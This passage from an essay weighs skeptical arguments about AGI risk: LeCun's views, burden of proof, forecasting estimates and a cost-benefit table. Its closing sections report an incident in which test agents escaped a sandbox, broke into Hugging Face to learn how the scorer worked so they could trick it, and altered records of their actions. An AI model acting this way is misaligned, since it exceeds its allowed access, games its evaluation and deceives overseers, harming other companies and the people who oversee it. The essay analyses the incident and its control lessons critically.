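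He also expects limits based on training computation to become less effective over time, which matters a great deal if LLMs are not the route to AGI. A rule that applies only to very large training runs would not cover a small lab with a much better algorithm. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for international limits on computing power, partly addresses this by letting its proposed agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. But the agency would not know to lower the limit if the new algorithm were secret or obscure.

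This problem is more serious if AGI needs little hardware. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming chip might be roughly enough to run it at human speed, in which case no tolerable limit on hardware could stop people from running it. LeCun estimates that matching a brain would take 100,000 chips or more, and regulators could hardly overlook a cluster of that size. Anyone who accepts LeCun's estimate should therefore consider hardware limits more workable than Byrnes does, even for a design that is not an LLM.

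Byrnes thinks a pause on large training runs could be harmful as well as ineffective. He wrote in a 2023 post that if AGI will come from something other than LLMs, a lack of better algorithms is holding it back, and researchers who could not train bigger models would spend more time looking for them. In June 2026 he stood by the post but regretted having said that LLMs would "plateau", observing that chess programs also keep getting better and are not going to take over the world.

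Several readers objected that LLMs speed up all research, including the search for new algorithms, so holding them back would slow that search too. Byrnes replied that he saw LLM assistants as one more convenience for programmers, like a good software library. That was reasonable in 2023 but is less so now that agents can do all the engineering for a research project, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues. But a pause on new training runs would leave existing agents in use. Byrnes said he was not very confident about the net effect, which has since become harder to judge.

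He suggests that researchers stop publishing ideas that could lead to AGI, and that their managers stop rewarding them for publishing. He expects this to gain only a little time. The drawback, clear from LeCun's argument, is that people outside the lab couldn't examine a design they had never seen.

LeCun opposes regulating AI research and development, mainly because he fears that regulating open research would leave a few companies in control of AI, as The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports. In 2023 he told an audience that keeping AI research "under lock and key" would be a mistake. He told the Financial Times that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive" and accused large companies of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. He does accept rules for products.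 TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reports that he expects companies that use AI in an industry such as pharmaceuticals to follow that industry's existing rules.

LeCun worked for Meta, which released its models openly and stood to lose from such rules, but the worry about regulatory capture is reasonable and Ball shares it. Capture would matter even more if AGI were close. The line between research and products is harder to defend, because a machine could escape human control before anyone sells it. LeCun's complaint that labs are bad at containing their agents is about how they conduct research, which rules for finished products would not fix.

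His comparison with regulating jet airlines in 1925 also leaves out the Air Commerce Act, which the United States passed in 1926. Under the Act, the government began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The law did not mention jets, but when American airlines started flying them in 1958, the country had more than 30 years of experience in regulating aircraft.

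## Who has to prove what

Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He could defend this without a theory of intelligence by pointing to poor machine translation and AI researchers' long record of promising too much. Anyone in 2015 who said that human-level AI was 20 years off had to explain why this forecast was better than the earlier ones.

But such a record is a reason to avoid confidence in either direction. General ignorance was enough to justify saying "nobody knows, and probably not soon", but Ng's figure of hundreds of years needed much more support.

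The architecture version has a heavier burden of proof because it is a claim that a whole class of systems cannot do something, however much money and ingenuity people put into them. Physicists can make such a claim about perpetual-motion machines because their theory rules out every design. Without a theory, the next best support is a long record of failure by people with strong reasons to succeed. LeCun has neither for LLMs. His one mathematical argument depends on assumptions that working systems violate, and the models have kept doing things that skeptics expected them to fail at.

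Nobody has shown that LLMs *will* reach AGI, and a skeptic can point this out without relying on any theory. But the lack of proof does not justify waiting. An inspector who hasn't looked at a building's wiring can't certify it as safe just because nobody has proved it faulty. Even with a complete proof that LLMs cannot reach AGI, the skeptic would still need evidence about every other route to it.

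### Why skeptics think the burden is not theirs

Many skeptics reply that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that few claims are more extraordinary than the extinction of humanity by software. The rule is sound, but the amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. The claim that AI will kill everyone needs overwhelming evidence, much more than the claim that the chance is a few percent and that researchers should therefore start work. Skeptics can make extraordinary claims too. Bouchard, for example, estimates that an industry that has bet hundreds of billions of dollars on a goal has less than one chance in a thousand of reaching it within seven years.

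Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity because nobody can justify such a number to someone who doubts it. An insurer can justify the chance that a driver will crash by counting crashes among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar past events to count. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the risk from asteroids larger than any they have seen hit Earth, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or politics. That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously from person to person.

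Their main example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and trained forecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Forecasters' track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the difference matters so rarely that, even under the scoring rule that exposes the flaw faster, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

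They conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". In their view, a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions, such as a ban on openly releasing some models, must justify their estimates first.

The argument is strong against precise estimates of the risk, but it applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Nobody has a track record of telling a 0.1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 5% chance, so "practically zero" is as much a guess as 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to know which policies raise it.

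They do not recommend waiting, either. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A duty to report serious incidents would fit that description, as would training people to investigate them.

LeCun also argues that alarm itself does harm. Axios reports that he sees the real danger as people making life-altering decisions because of exaggerated claims about AI, and that he says students still need to go to college. In his October interview with Forlini, he called warnings from the heads of AI labs "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Forlini adds that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counseling or taken time off because they fear their work could do serious harm. These harms are real, but they come from what people say about the danger,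 and a government can test models and train investigators without telling young people that catastrophe is imminent.

### Bengio's demand for strong evidence

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, has debated AI risk with LeCun many times. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he puts the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about. He sees a plausible case that the race to AGI could end in disaster, and because the stakes are very high, he wants "very strong evidence" before anybody dismisses the danger. He finds that most arguments for dismissing it fall far short of that standard, and that many are only the intuitions of people who feel certain.

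Bengio agreed with skeptics that chatbots did not reason and plan as well as people, and that AGI might need new breakthroughs. His example of an advanced model at the time was GPT-4. But he wrote that nobody could be sure AGI would not come from "adding some trick on top of current methods". He had in mind a breakthrough that would combine GPT-4's knowledge with AlphaGo's planning ability. He also admitted that, before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers had expected such abilities to take decades.

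He also argues that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to set up, and that nobody knows whether AGI will take that long. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 he still did not think a technical solution would be enough by itself, because people could misuse even a safe method for political ends. If he is right, a later breakthrough in safety research would not make up for a delay in setting up these institutions.

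People could demand strong evidence of safety for any imaginable disaster, provided it was bad enough. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Bengio answers that the probabilities are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that number, because they think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' guesses. Bengio trusts it about as much as he trusts economists' long-range forecasts, and he agrees that it isn't enough to drive policy on its own.

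The two sides agree that the numbers are poor, but disagree about what to do in the meantime. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. An outsider who can't tell which group is wrong should not be 99% sure of either. But they may not need to be that sure, because the confidence a decision requires depends on the decision's downsides.

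### How sure a person must be before waiting

Let K be the extra cost of starting to prepare now instead of later, and D the loss in a catastrophe. P is the chance that AGI arrives too early for people who waited. As before, r is the chance that AGI then leads to catastrophe, and s is the share of that risk that an early start would remove. Starting now is worth the cost if

P × r × s × D > K

Waiting is therefore justified only if P is less than

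K / (r × s × D)

Suppose that r is 10%, that an early start would remove only a tenth of the risk, and that the loss would be $1,000 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in eight or nine years. Starting now is then worth $10 trillion on average if AGI comes early. If starting now costs an extra $100 billion, waiting makes sense only when P is below 1%, so a person who wants to wait has to be more than 99% sure that AGI will not come early. The table gives the confidence needed for other costs and losses. "None" means that starting now would at best break even, even if AGI were certain to come early.

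| Extra cost of starting now | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion | Loss of $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| $100 billion | None | 90% | 99% |
| $1 trillion | None | None | 90% |
| $10 trillion | None | None | None |

These figures are illustrations, and most people would count human extinction as a far greater loss than nine years of output. But the figures show that how strong a skeptic's evidence has to be depends on what kind of preparation the skeptic rejects. With these numbers, a skeptic would have to be nearly certain to reject a cheap program of research and reporting, but would need no certainty to reject a worldwide halt costing $10 trillion.

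The claim about LLMs often makes no difference to the decision. In one earlier example, accepting LeCun's view of LLMs lowered the chance of AGI only from 32.5% to about 26%. Using either figure as P gives the same decision in every cell of the table. For someone whose worry rested mainly on LLMs, the chance fell from 43% to about 6%, which would reverse the decision in the cells marked 90%.

The tournament medians can replace P × r, since they are estimates of catastrophe itself. With the largest loss in the table, an early start would be worth $3 trillion using the AI experts' median and $380 billion using the forecasting experts'. A $100 billion program would be worth its cost on either median, but a $1 trillion program only on the AI experts'. However, those estimates run to 2100, and a delay of a few years would affect only part of the risk, so a tenth may be too high for s. If an early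 start removed only 1% of the risk, even the $100 billion program would cost more than it was worth on the forecasting experts' median.

Much of the disagreement is about s, which doesn't depend on whether LLMs can reach AGI. If LeCun is right that nobody can do useful work before seeing a design, s is zero and no probability of AGI, however high, would justify the expense. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about restrictions, s is negative for that kind of policy.

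They also warn against letting such calculations decide policy, because a large enough D makes any chance of extinction outweigh everything else. Keeping D finite avoids the worst of this. The answer still depends on numbers nobody can check, so the calculation is more useful for finding which numbers matter than for choosing a budget.

### A warning that comes in time

People who wait to worry about AI catastrophe usually expect some sign that it is time to start. For LeCun, that sign is a machine that learns as well as a cat. The absence of such a machine is reassuring only to the extent that one would probably appear before AI became dangerous.

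Suppose someone puts the chance of dangerous AI within a few years at 20%. Suppose also that a cat-level machine would have appeared by now in half of the cases where the danger is that close, and in none of the others. The absence of such a machine then lowers the estimate only to about 11%. If it would have appeared in 90% of those cases, the estimate falls to about 2%.

Which figure is closer depends on how AGI arrives. If LeCun's own approach succeeds, a cat-level machine will probably come first. If LLMs become dangerous through skill with software and language, people may never see one beforehand. People relying on the criterion could therefore get a warning if AGI came from LeCun's approach, but not if he was wrong about LLMs, which is when they would most need one.

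Tests of particular abilities have been a better guide to what models can do. In July 2026, when no machine had reached cat-level intelligence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Barry (2026) reports that Epoch had already expected leading models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks.

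Similar tests could eventually show that the architecture version is wrong. The evidence could be an LLM-based agent that keeps getting better at a job for months, as a new employee does, or one that produces good open-ended research, which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not do. LeCun could say now which of these would change his mind. The argument also depends on other routes being slow, so somebody should watch those too, for example for a JEPA that chooses its own intermediate goals on a long task. Each of these signs would remove a reason to think AGI is distant, though none would prove that it is close.

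People would also have to heed a warning and stop. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that a superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity, and that people could intervene at each. They have little faith in the checkpoints after it is built, such as switching it off, because it would probably have prepared for them. They see more promise in the decision whether to build it, but doubt that people would reliably recognize what they were about to build or cooperate to prevent it. Models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and no leading lab joined the pause that the 2023 open letter asked for.

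### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked a real company while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called this the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The immediate damage was limited, though Booth points out that the same behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and took the incident as a warning "to not make them smarter".

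LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about it. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

He is right about the sandboxes. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes the investigations into the break-in. OpenAI learned of it a week after it happened, because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

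His description of the agents is only half right. OpenAI had asked them to solve a set of security problems, a few of which may have been impossible, and they tried very hard to solve them. But nobody had asked them to attack another company, and OpenAI called the behavior unintended. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. Some agents altered the records of their actions. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways that nobody intended.

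People who worry about AI have long expected this kind of obedience. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. If "exactly what they've been asked" includes breaking into another company, the phrase describes the danger and gives no reason to dismiss it.

Gary Marcus, like LeCun, dislikes dramatic language about the agents. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), he objects to a widely read post that described them as a series of secret civilizations. He quotes the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who also rejected that language but thought the incident showed a need to "massively improve" testing and sandboxes. A person can regard the agents as ordinary software and still think these improvements are urgent.

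LeCun's strongest point is that the break-in was "totally preventable", which is probably true, but nobody prevented it. According to a New York Times summary reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees had told top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. If the summary is accurate, staff saw the weakness and managers were in a hurry, so ignorance of cybersecurity was not the whole problem.

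LeCun's defense resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, which society has good reason to correct anyway, so there is little need to devote many resources to AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting ordinary failings would prevent many serious harms. But almost any accident counts as human error if traced back far enough, so the argument doesn't help people identify which errors to correct. To identify them, people may have to study the same takeover scenarios that supposedly need little attention. For example, a lab will watch for hundreds of agents working together to escape only if someone has considered that possibility.

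### From too early to under control

LeCun's comparison of AI with jets has changed since 2023. That June, Fortune reported, he used the turbojet as an example of a machine that nobody could have made safe before it was invented. In Seoul in October 2026, according to 박, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards. His argument is now about control rather than timing, and it depends on standards that somebody still has to write, test and get companies to follow.

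LeCun still claims that worry is premature, but that can't explain why he is not worried "at all". His own fullest estimate allows for human-level AI in 2034, and anyone who thought it might arrive then, and might be uncontrollable, would have some reason to worry now. His complete lack of concern makes sense only if he also believes that people will be able to control human-level AI.

If an LLM reached AGI next year, LeCun would have been wrong about the architecture, but his arguments about guardrails and safety standards would be no weaker. If he is right about LLMs, but machines with world models reach human level in 2036 and labs contain them as badly as OpenAI contained its agents, the limits of LLMs won't protect anyone. His conclusion about extinction, as distinct from when to begin work, now depends more on control than on the limits of LLMs.

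That changes what he has to prove. An airliner's manufacturer has to show that it is safe before it carries passengers; the passengers don't have to show that it will crash. If AI is to be safer than jets, its builders should have to meet at least that standard. Their record so far includes the July test, which OpenAI ran in an environment that was supposed to be "highly isolated", as Ortutay and colleagues report.
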